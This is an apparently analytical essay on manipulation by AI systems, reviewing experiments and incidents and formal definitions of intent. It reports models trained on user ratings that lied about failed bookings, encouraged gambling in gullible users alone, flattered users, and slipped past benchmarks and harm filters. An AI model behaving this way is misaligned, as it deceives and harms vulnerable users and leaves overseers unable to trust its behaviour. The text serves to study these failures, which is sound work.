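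A more precise response is to look at which features of the learner the objective rewards changing. A teacher paid by the lesson may keep a student by improving her Spanish or by making her doubt that she could manage alone. A diagram with separate nodes for her skill and her confidence shows both paths, and a path-specific objective could block the one through confidence and leave the one through skill open. Assistants A and B may both earn reward through the learner's fear of losing her streak. To block that path but not the one through grammar, the designers need a reason why an assistant may influence her knowledge but not her fear, and neither reward provides that reason.

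## What systems trained on approval and engagement learn to do

An objective can reward a system for playing on people's fears, but training doesn't always find the behaviour that would earn the most reward. The most direct test is to train a well-behaved model on users' approval and compare its behaviour before and after. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

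### Training on simulated approval

Ratings such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down are attractive training data because users give them for free, while companies have to pay annotators. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already safety-trained, and put it in four kinds of conversation. Simulated users wanted support with a personal problem such as gambling, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something risky, or an opinion on a political question. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations.

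A language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. They repeated this process with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings of its replies stopped rising.

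Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone, and it could find a new tactic only through chance variation in its replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to drink, steal or gamble. When one user, a pharmacist, considered selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, the model called this "more like a temporary loan". It also agreed with extreme political opinions and left out the dangers when people asked about risky activities.

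In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they gave poor ratings when the model admitted to an error. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. At other times it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or questioned the trip, asking one user about going to New York "with this weather".

Real booking tools usually work, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. In the advice conversations, for example, users who took the risk always had a good time and rated the assistant highly. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce manipulative behaviour when ratings favour it, but it doesn't show how often real ratings favour it. The effect also appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The researchers also tried rewarding conversations of up to ten turns, where earlier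 work on incentives predicts more manipulation, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

Not everyone who asks a chatbot for help with gambling is likely to reward it for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the support conversations into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others preferred sensible advice, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

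Training on user ratings can reward a model for encouraging only the gameable users. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, and that encouraging a gambler raises the rating by 5 points if the user is gameable and lowers it by 5 points otherwise. A model that encouraged everyone would lower its average rating by 4.8 points, while one that encouraged only the gameable users would raise it by 0.1. To get this small gain, the model has to tell the two groups apart.

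The researchers tested one trained model on two almost identical users who had the same problem but different character traits. The model advised one well and encouraged the other's harmful habit. The harmful reply looks bad on its own, but an evaluator might never come across it. Even if the model misbehaved with every gameable user, someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

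A system that treats users differently isn't necessarily manipulating them. A good counsellor speaks differently to a dependent client than to an independent one. The difference is manipulative when it serves the counsellor's interests rather than the client's needs, but the two are hard to tell apart when users are gullible.

In another version of the experiment, Williams and colleagues had half of the users reward harmful encouragement. The background notes differed only in favourite colour, which was red for these users and blue for the rest. The model learned to treat the two groups differently, and it learned to do harm faster than when the notes called people gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

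This is the clearest case for comparing a system's behaviour across users. A user's favourite colour predicted how they would rate the replies but had no bearing on whether encouraging them to gamble would help them, so only the ratings can explain why the model treated the groups differently. With gullible and independent gamblers, by contrast, a company might argue that the gullible ones need gentler handling.

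The experiment also shows how hard such a comparison could be. An auditor who varied age, income and loneliness would have found nothing, because the model was responding to colour. In a further version, all users had identical openings and no distinguishing notes, so the model could identify gameable users only from what they said later in the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. An auditor who changed one line in a user's profile would miss this as well.

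### What standard tests and safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on three public benchmarks. The first measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The second measures whether it is kinder about a poem or an argument when the user claims to have written it. The third measures toxic language in the model's sentence completions. Even when every simulated user had rewarded harm, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of users had rewarded it, there was no difference in scores. The researchers had expected the benchmarks to detect the problem because the harmful behaviour had spread to other situations in their own tests.

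Extra safety training made the models look better than they were. The researchers mixed standard examples of safe and unsafe replies into the training data. In some runs, these examples made up three quarters of the data. The added examples improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harm in the support conversations.

They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before each round of training, and tried four versions of the filter. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the support and political conversations, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the filter was explicitly instructed that hiding an error counted as deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead talked more users out of booking,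 which the filter often let through.

Using a language model to inspect the finished system has the same weakness, because a judge that misses subtle steering during training will miss it afterwards. The judge also needs to see the system's replies to the kinds of users that appeared in its training, which normally only the developer can arrange.

The researchers then asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It also often wrote that it would mislead the user for this supposed benefit, but left this out of the reply. An evaluator who read the reasoning would therefore have learned more than one who saw only the replies. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion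 from it.

### When people have to judge the answers

The simulated users in the booking conversations gave good ratings to false statements because they couldn't check them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar effect with real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a reward model to predict people's judgements and then trains the main model to get high scores from it.

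They tested two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and earned more for being correct. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong overall, and how often they accepted a wrong output, before and after RLHF.

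| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' errors | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, from general preferences between chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. After RLHF, the models' accuracy had barely improved, but people approved of their outputs more often. The reading model backed wrong answers with more convincing made-up quotations and statistics. The programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a handful of outputs could be fooled in the same way.

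The study is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code and found that, in the reading task, the program cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the text at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Wen told Chandna et al. that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either, but those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

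Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full texts and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting less accurate. When they shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward still didn't rise as accuracy fell, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, but they found that its instructions were also cut short in about a third of cases.

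The error rates in the table still describe what happened when people judged those models, but they are poor evidence that RLHF normally makes models misleading. They fit a narrower claim, that a model learns to sound right when a plausible answer earns the same reward as a true one. The three critics, including Carroll, who also co-led the experiment with simulated users, accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in a commercial product trained on users' ratings.

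### Ratings from real users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that in this update the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

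OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user results. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor test for flattery it learned from user ratings, because both measure approval.

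OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and published no comparison of the same update with and without the user ratings, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison at Meta, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. People use it on about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to remain active in the second week. They randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

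Placing a moderate weight on Love reactions in training raised their rate by 9.7% compared with no weight, and a high weight raised it by 28%. The replies became more cheerful, but their helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell by 4% and 16% respectively. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the high one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely to have one. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting.

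This is good causal evidence that real users' approval changes what a chatbot does. Meta chose to train on a signal associated with people coming back and got a chatbot that ended conversations too soon, which suggests that a company's aims are an unreliable guide to how its chatbot will behave. The study is weaker evidence of manipulation, because a premature "Bye! Sending love!" is irritating but hardly exploits anyone. However, it reports averages and differences between kinds of use, so it can't rule out the sort of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

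Their experiment also assumed that at least a few people reward replies that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They used an automated tool to look for conversations that might distort someone's view of reality, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, with instructions such as to wait three or four hours first. Some users, including one who said "it wasn't me", later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

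The most common severe risk, that of distorting reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three types received more thumbs-up than average. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Training on user ratings or on that model's scores could therefore reinforce some of this behaviour.

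Sharma and colleagues don't show that such training caused it. People who want a chatbot to make their decisions may ask it to and be pleased when it does. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers are unsure why, and the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

Rewarding a chatbot for users' heart reactions favours pleasant endings to conversations, whereas rewarding it for time spent in the app would favour prolonging them. Five of the six companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied behaved more as if they were rewarded for time spent, with manipulative replies to 37.4% of goodbyes overall. GPT-4o stood in for real customers, writing the user's side of a four-message exchange, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The manipulative replies therefore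 came after only a brief exchange with a new user.

To measure the effect on real people, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion chatbot. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 adults said goodbye and each received one of six replies. Those who got a neutral farewell stayed 16 more seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who got a reply hinting at something left to say ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. The other four tactics, which included pleading and pretending to grab the user's arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

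Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger helped explain why people answered the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Of 250 people who wrote back after one of these replies, about three quarters said again that they were leaving, and many were polite. In a repeat with a nationally representative sample, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

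In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and said how they would react. Those who read the reply with the grabbed arm were much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. The hint had no such effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would get little warning about the hint, which was the most effective tactic.

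These transcripts are what we would expect from systems trained to keep people talking. The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their operators have a reason to want longer conversations. But De Freitas and colleagues could not see how any of the apps had been trained, and the replies could have other causes. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random. Character.ai's users create characters themselves, and someone may have written a clingy one. A character that grabs a departing user by the arm is also following a convention of online role-play.

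Popularity may have partly taken the place of training. If characters who protest at goodbyes hold people's attention for longer, they may rise in the app's rankings, even if nobody trains a model on the time users spend. The rankings would then favour clingy characters, much as a company's tests favour whichever version of a news feed gets the most clicks.

### Imitation and agreeableness

The companion apps could also be imitating human writing, in which many people plead with a lover not to leave. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't know how much of language models' sycophancy comes from such text and how much from later training. In the political conversations they studied, the model was already quite sycophantic before they trained it on ratings.

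However, imitation can't explain the changes in the experiments by Williams and Han, because each compared versions of a model that had learned from the same human text but then received different rewards. The companion-app study has no such comparison, so imitation could still explain its results.

Differences between recent models also suggest that human text is only part of the explanation. In *CogManip*, a June 2026 benchmark by Yue and colleagues, sycophantic feedback was among the three most common tactics across thirteen models. GPT-5.4 scored lower on manipulation than other models of similar general ability. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that later training can separate ability from manipulation, which is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of one model with different training. The benchmark also instructed every model to pursue a hidden target, so the scores reflect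 how models respond to such instructions more than what they learned from ratings.

Agreeableness explains more of the evidence than imitation does. A model that had become more agreeable would flatter ChatGPT users, endorse extreme political views and support a gambler's wish to gamble, without aiming to change anyone. It would also get more hearts and thumbs-up.

But an agreeable booking assistant would not try to talk people out of trips they had asked for. General agreeableness also doesn't explain why a model would encourage gamblers who like red and advise those who like blue to stop. Still, a model could produce either result without predicting how its words would affect anyone. Training could have reinforced a habit of questioning the trip whenever a booking fails just because that habit earned good ratings.

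## Intent: whether the system acts in order to change the person

A system intends an effect if it acts as it does because of that effect, whether or not the system is conscious. For example, a booking assistant that questions the user's trip after every failed booking may do so out of habit, or because people who give up on a trip won't mind that the booking failed. Its replies would be the same in either case. But if users stopped caring about failed bookings, an assistant acting out of habit would keep questioning their trips, while one that had been doing it to make them mind less would stop.

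### Whether manipulators have to mean it

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence. In a version that Carroll and colleagues quote, a manipulator intentionally influences someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Under this definition, if software can't have intentions, only the people who build or run it can manipulate anyone, and a guilt trip the software produces without any of them planning it isn't manipulation.

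According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron (2014) holds that manipulators need only aim to get someone to do what they want and be reckless about how they do it. They may not even be aware of the aim. Kate Manne (2014) gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, although Joan has never consciously intended that. Most people would probably still call the presents manipulative. Small children can also manipulate their parents long before they can form complicated intentions.

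Baron's account suits software better than Susser's does. An assistant rewarded for renewals may have learned something like an aim, and it gets the same reward however it gets people to renew. On Baron's account, it could be manipulating people without being aware of it.

Michael Klenk (2022) describes manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons for the other person to do what the manipulator wants. Moti Gorin (2018) describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", even if it leaves the person's ability to reason intact. A salesman who knowingly uses a bad argument fits both descriptions. One who repeats whatever sold best last month, without considering whether it gives customers a reason to buy, fits only Klenk's. Duolingo's reminder system resembles the second salesman, because it records whether people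 did a lesson but not why. Under Klenk's account, the system might therefore be manipulative even when the most effective reminder is "Your exam is on Friday", which seems too broad.

The Encyclopedia lists several views of algorithms that influence people in ways we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. We could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and deny that algorithms manipulate. We could say that they manipulate in a looser sense, or adopt a definition like Klenk's. We could also attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. Knowing whether software can have aims helps us choose among these views, and several researchers have tried to define intent without presupposing a mind.

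### Formal definitions

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) first defines intended actions. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to have higher utility, which is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. Someone who has an epileptic seizure had no alternative, so the seizure was not intended.

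This definition doesn't tell us why the agent acted. To find out whether it acted for the sake of some outcome *O*, they compare the action with an alternative that would produce the same *O*:

expected utility of the action ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with *O* as the action would have made it

If this holds, the agent no longer needs the action once it can get *O* without it. *O* may be a set of outcomes, but it must be minimal, so that the condition fails if we remove any of them. This excludes side effects. In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, while Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis intends only Rufus's death, because he wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but still would if Sibella were.

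On their account, an agent intends a *particular* result only if it also regards that result as the best of the possible ones. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this account but rejects the requirement that an intended result be the best possible. Its counterexample is a video recommender that earns reward when people watch, and earns the most when someone falls asleep with the app playing. The recommender can't make anyone fall asleep, yet the requirement implies that it intends only this viewing. The paper instead counts a result as intended only in circumstances where the agent believes its choice makes a difference. Informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action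 would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
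- It can observe or infer the result.
- It foresees that its action can cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

The second half of the last condition lets a court infer an aim from a choice, such as firing a loaded gun at someone's head. But it makes the definition very broad. If assistant A knows that mentioning the streak makes renewal more likely, it meets all four conditions for intending renewal, even if it is indifferent to whether anyone pays.

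### Why assistant B mentions the streak

Suppose a renewal is worth 1 to assistant B. The streak message raises the chance of renewal from 0.5 to 0.7, but it annoys some people, and the resulting lower user ratings subtract 0.02. Sending the message is worth 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.68 and staying silent is worth 0.50, so B sends it. If renewal were guaranteed either way, sending would be worth 0.98 and silence 1.00, so B would stay silent. Renewal was therefore its reason for sending the message. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition gives the same answer, because if silence also gave a 0.7 chance of renewal, it would be worth 0.70, and B would choose it over sending the message for 0.68.

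Assistant A gets a reward of 1 if the learner is still practising in three months. The message raises the chance of this from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers ratings by the same amount. She can practise on a free version of the app, and to keep the arithmetic simple, paying and practising don't affect each other.

| What is guaranteed | B: send / stay silent | A: send / stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.40 |
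| She renews | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.40 |
| She keeps practising | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 1.00 |

Assistant A keeps sending the message when the user is certain to renew, but stops when the user is certain to practice. This difference distinguishes it from the other assistant, which gave the original user identical replies.

The result depends on the free version. Without it, and if everyone who subscribes practises, A can get the learner to practise only by getting her to renew. A's values in the first two rows are then the same as B's, and A also stops when renewal is guaranteed. A intends renewal too, but as a means to practice. An evaluator who guaranteed only renewal would conclude that A and B had the same purpose. To distinguish them, the evaluator would have to guarantee that the learner practises in some other way, perhaps at an evening class. A would then not send the message, but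 B still would.

Mixed rewards are also a problem. If an assistant earns 1 for renewal and 1 for practice, it still has a reason to send the message when only one is guaranteed, and it stops only when both are. The formal definitions allow for this by considering sets of outcomes, but an evaluator who guaranteed one outcome at a time could easily miss it. A company could exploit this by adding a reward for practice worth just over a tenth of the reward for renewal. The assistant would then keep sending the message when renewal was guaranteed, and the company could present this as evidence that renewal wasn't the assistant's reason.

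The answer can also depend on which alternative we compare the message with. B could have offered a discount that also raised the chance of renewal to 0.7 but cost 0.10, making it worth 0.60. B sends the streak message to get a renewal if the alternative is silence, but to save money if the alternative is the discount, since the chance of renewal is then the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives open and accept that people may disagree about it. When someone accuses a company of manipulation, the discount may be the more useful comparison, because it shows how much the company saved by working on the learner's feelings.

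If the message drives nobody away, then of every 100 people who receive it, 50 would have renewed anyway, 20 renew because of it, and 30 leave. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, B intentionally causes only the 20 renewals. That is a sensible way to count successes, but B also tried to keep the 30 who left. Ashton's definition covers these attempts because it applies at the moment of acting, regardless of the outcome. An assassin who fires from very far away intends to kill even if he will probably miss. Similarly, an assistant that tries the line about the heartbroken mascot intends to keep the learner subscribed, even if she cancels.

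### Which system adapts

The example gave B's reward, but an outsider usually doesn't know what a system values or believes. Ward and colleagues therefore also define intent by behaviour alone. Their test is to guarantee an outcome in the system's surroundings and observe whether the system then acts differently. They prove that this test gives the same answer as the definition based on the system's beliefs and utility, provided that the system would choose the best policy after any such change and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

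Both conditions matter for B. If sending the message carried no utility penalty, sending it and staying silent would each be worth 1.00 once renewal was guaranteed, so B might well keep sending it. The definition based on utility would still count renewal as intended, because silence would be just as good, but an observer would see no change if B kept sending the message. In practice, the test works best on tactics that carry a utility penalty for the system.

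*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will learn to go left if someone keeps moving the cheese to the left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat won't adapt either if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. On this definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

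The same is true of many trained systems. Suppose users grow tired of streaks, so that mentioning one makes them more likely to cancel. If B's policy is frozen and can't respond to this, it will keep mentioning streaks. It would also keep mentioning them to people who were certain to renew, so the behavioural test would find no intent. But if the company retrains B every month on renewals, the next version will drop the streak and use something else that gets people to renew. The training process and the assistant together adapt, even though the assistant alone does not, so finding no intent in a frozen assistant doesn't rule out intent in the process that produced it.

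A language model may be different, because it can respond to what it learns during a conversation. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough for their definition to apply approximately, though they acknowledge it is unclear how far language models meet its assumptions.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes Kenton and colleagues' method for relying on special variables that describe how the other variables behave. We can write essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, but the method finds an agent in only one version. The paper also calls the method too theoretical to apply in practice. Neither criticism rules out the basic idea of looking for adaptation, but whether the method finds an agent may partly depend on how someone drew the diagram.

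### Means and side effects

Suppose some people who read the streak message wrongly conclude that cancelling will erase their progress. B can predict this. Whether B intends the false belief depends on whether people renew because of it.

If the person already holds the false belief, B has no reason to send the message. Her chance of renewing is 0.7 either way, so silence is worth 0.70 and the message 0.68. B therefore intends the false belief as a means to renewal. Criminal law also treats means as intended. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he had nonetheless intended to corrupt a public official.

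But perhaps people renew only because they hate to see the count return to zero, and the false belief doesn't affect their decision. B would then send the message even to someone who already had the belief, so the belief is a side effect. In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

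The law sometimes treats a foreseen side effect as intended. Someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb works. This is called *oblique intent*, and in England it is enough for a murder conviction in some cases. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the bomber doesn't intend the deaths. Ashton applies the definition to this example in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) and proposes an extension to cover it. Like the unextended definition, Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent.

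Oblique intent requires near certainty, which is rare when a message affects people differently. If 5% of readers form the false belief, B can't be nearly certain that any particular reader will. Yet if 100 people read the message, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. Ashton points out that automation can turn a tiny risk into a near certainty in this way. A lawyer would more naturally call B's conduct reckless, which in American model legislation means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If B should have known about the risk but didn't, a lawyer would call the conduct negligent.

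If the false belief is what makes the learner renew, B has tricked her. If the belief is only a side effect, B has still misinformed her, and the company should correct the message. But a charge of manipulation would then have to rest on her reluctance to lose the streak, because the belief isn't how B got her to stay.

But B may have learned only that a certain message leads to renewals, and nothing about beliefs. If so, B's model of the world doesn't include the false belief, so B can't intend it, even if the message works by producing it. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which another Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend this death.

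This sort of ignorance is probably common in systems trained on results, because a renewal earns the same reward whether a true belief or a false one produced it. It would be strange if B's ignorance ruled out its having manipulated the learner, and Baron and Klenk can explain why it doesn't. B pursues renewals, and nothing makes its choice of message depend on whether it gives her a good reason to renew.

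The distinction between means and side effects also depends on how finely we describe what happened. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if their model separates hitting the man from his death, that person intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model treats these as one event, the person intends the death. A company could similarly separate a learner's fear of losing her streak from her distress about it, and say that its assistant intended only the fear.

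### Three difficult cases

Suppose a learner wants to pass an exam in June but keeps putting off her studies. To get her to start, assistant A tells her that the exam is now in May. A intends her to believe this falsehood, because it would say nothing if she already thought the exam was in May or was certain to study anyway. A has the same goal as she does, and the lie may well help her pass. Most people would still say that A manipulated her. Massimo Renzo, whom the Encyclopedia quotes on such cases, argues that a benevolent manipulator treats someone's happiness as an end but does not treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends.

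An intent criterion based only on a system's final goal would clear A. To count the lie as manipulation, the criterion has to include the means A intended. A still manipulated her, even if its good objective excuses doing so. The same applies when A deliberately makes a learner feel more guilt than her situation deserves.

Suppose a chatbot earns reward only for selling loft insulation. It truthfully tells a homeowner that the work will cost $900 and save about $300 a year, and that he should fix a damp patch first. The chatbot is trying to change his mind for its own gain, and would stop if he had already ordered. Few people would call this manipulation, so intending to influence someone, even for selfish reasons, is not enough to make an act manipulative.

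We could test the chatbot in a house where insulation would save only $30 a year. If it advised the owner not to buy, its arguments would depend on whether there was a good reason to buy. We might become suspicious if it kept selling with a worse argument, because it would then be treating reasons as what Claudia Mills (1995) called "causal levers", useful only because they move people.

The first homeowner received good reasons, understood them and acted on them, so it seems wrong to say that the chatbot manipulated him. On Klenk's account, though, the second result might mean that it did, since it disregarded whether its arguments revealed good reasons. That result shows that the first homeowner was lucky and that nobody should rely on the chatbot's advice. Klenk's account therefore works better for judging a system than for judging each of its conversations. A customer may mainly want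 to know whether the chatbot manipulated him, but a regulator deciding whether to allow it on the market needs to know how it would treat the owner of the second house.

A model that imitates people can produce manipulative language without aiming to influence anyone. Suppose a model trained only to predict text answers a goodbye with "So you're leaving me too?", as a character in a novel might. If it would write the same line to someone who had already agreed to stay, it isn't writing the line to keep anyone. It is like a parrot that learned "Don't leave me" from a previous owner. Visitors may linger when they hear it, but we wouldn't accuse the parrot of manipulating them. If a café owner noticed that customers who heard the parrot ordered another coffee, and hung its cage by the exit for that reason, the owner would be manipulating them. A company that keeps a clingy chatbot because its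 users stay longer is doing much the same, even if the chatbot has no aim.

The defence that a model is only imitating also gets weaker as the imitation improves. A model that plays a clingy partner convincingly will plead while the user is leaving, stop once he agrees to stay, and try something else if pleading fails. Because its behaviour depends on whether he stays, it would count as having an intention under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition. Carroll and colleagues similarly distinguish incidental manipulation from a systematic pattern aimed at a particular result. A model has such a pattern, at least while it plays the part, if it copies how a manipulator chooses words rather than just the words.

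Intending to influence someone isn't sufficient for manipulation. Intending to give someone a false belief or an unreasonable fear comes much closer to being sufficient, though a magician deceives a willing audience without wronging anyone. A manipulator also doesn't have to intend the particular flaw in someone's thinking that makes the influence work, as Joan's presents and B's ignorance of beliefs suggest. A weaker requirement seems right, namely that a model, a training process or a person selected the influence because it works. Without that selection, a guilt trip may hurt the user just as much, but it is closer to an accident.

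Knowing a system's intent is most useful for predicting what it will do next. For example, a ban on mentioning streaks may be enough for an assistant that mentions them out of habit, but not for one that is trying to get users to renew their subscriptions, since it can try other tactics. This is true even if the two assistants produced identical transcripts before the ban.

### Whether "intent" is the wrong word

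Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that psychological words such as "intent", "values" and "memory" mislead people who govern AI systems, because the words imply a continuous person with an inner life. A model's outputs come from a statistical process, and behaviour that would reveal an intention in a human isn't reliable evidence of one in a model.

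Lasser-Chere and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which professed love for a journalist and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could leave the model "confused", and it introduced "tone" settings, which they compare to adjusting someone's temperament. They suggest that a more technical description might have drawn attention to other remedies, such as filters outside the model, but acknowledge that they can't show it would have changed what the engineers did.

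They also worry that this language shifts responsibility. If an AI system is said to have "intended" a result, the people who configured it may seem less to blame. They criticize the word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act for this reason.

The objection has little force against the formal definitions. "B intends renewals" means that B sends the message when this makes renewal more likely, and stops when renewal is certain anyway. This describes what B does under different conditions, and we could express it without the word "intent". Lasser-Chere and colleagues recommend several replacements, including "behavioral dispositions", which would work just as well. A statistical process can have such dispositions. Carroll and colleagues also make clear that their use of "intent" implies nothing about a system's mind or moral status.

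Their warning about evidence is more serious. If we learn that a salesman works on commission, we can predict a good deal about what he will do in new situations, because we know how people who want money tend to behave. We have much less basis for predicting what a model will do. A model that stopped mentioning the streak in ten tests might mention it in the eleventh because someone worded the prompt differently.

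Even a real change in behaviour can mislead us about intent. In one of Ward and colleagues' trials, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, their definition implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him. GPT-4 probably refused because the added sentence named the explosive, which led it to recognize the request as dangerous or give more weight to the danger. We therefore have to check that we changed only whether the outcome was guaranteed, and not how the system understood the situation, before we conclude that it intended the outcome.

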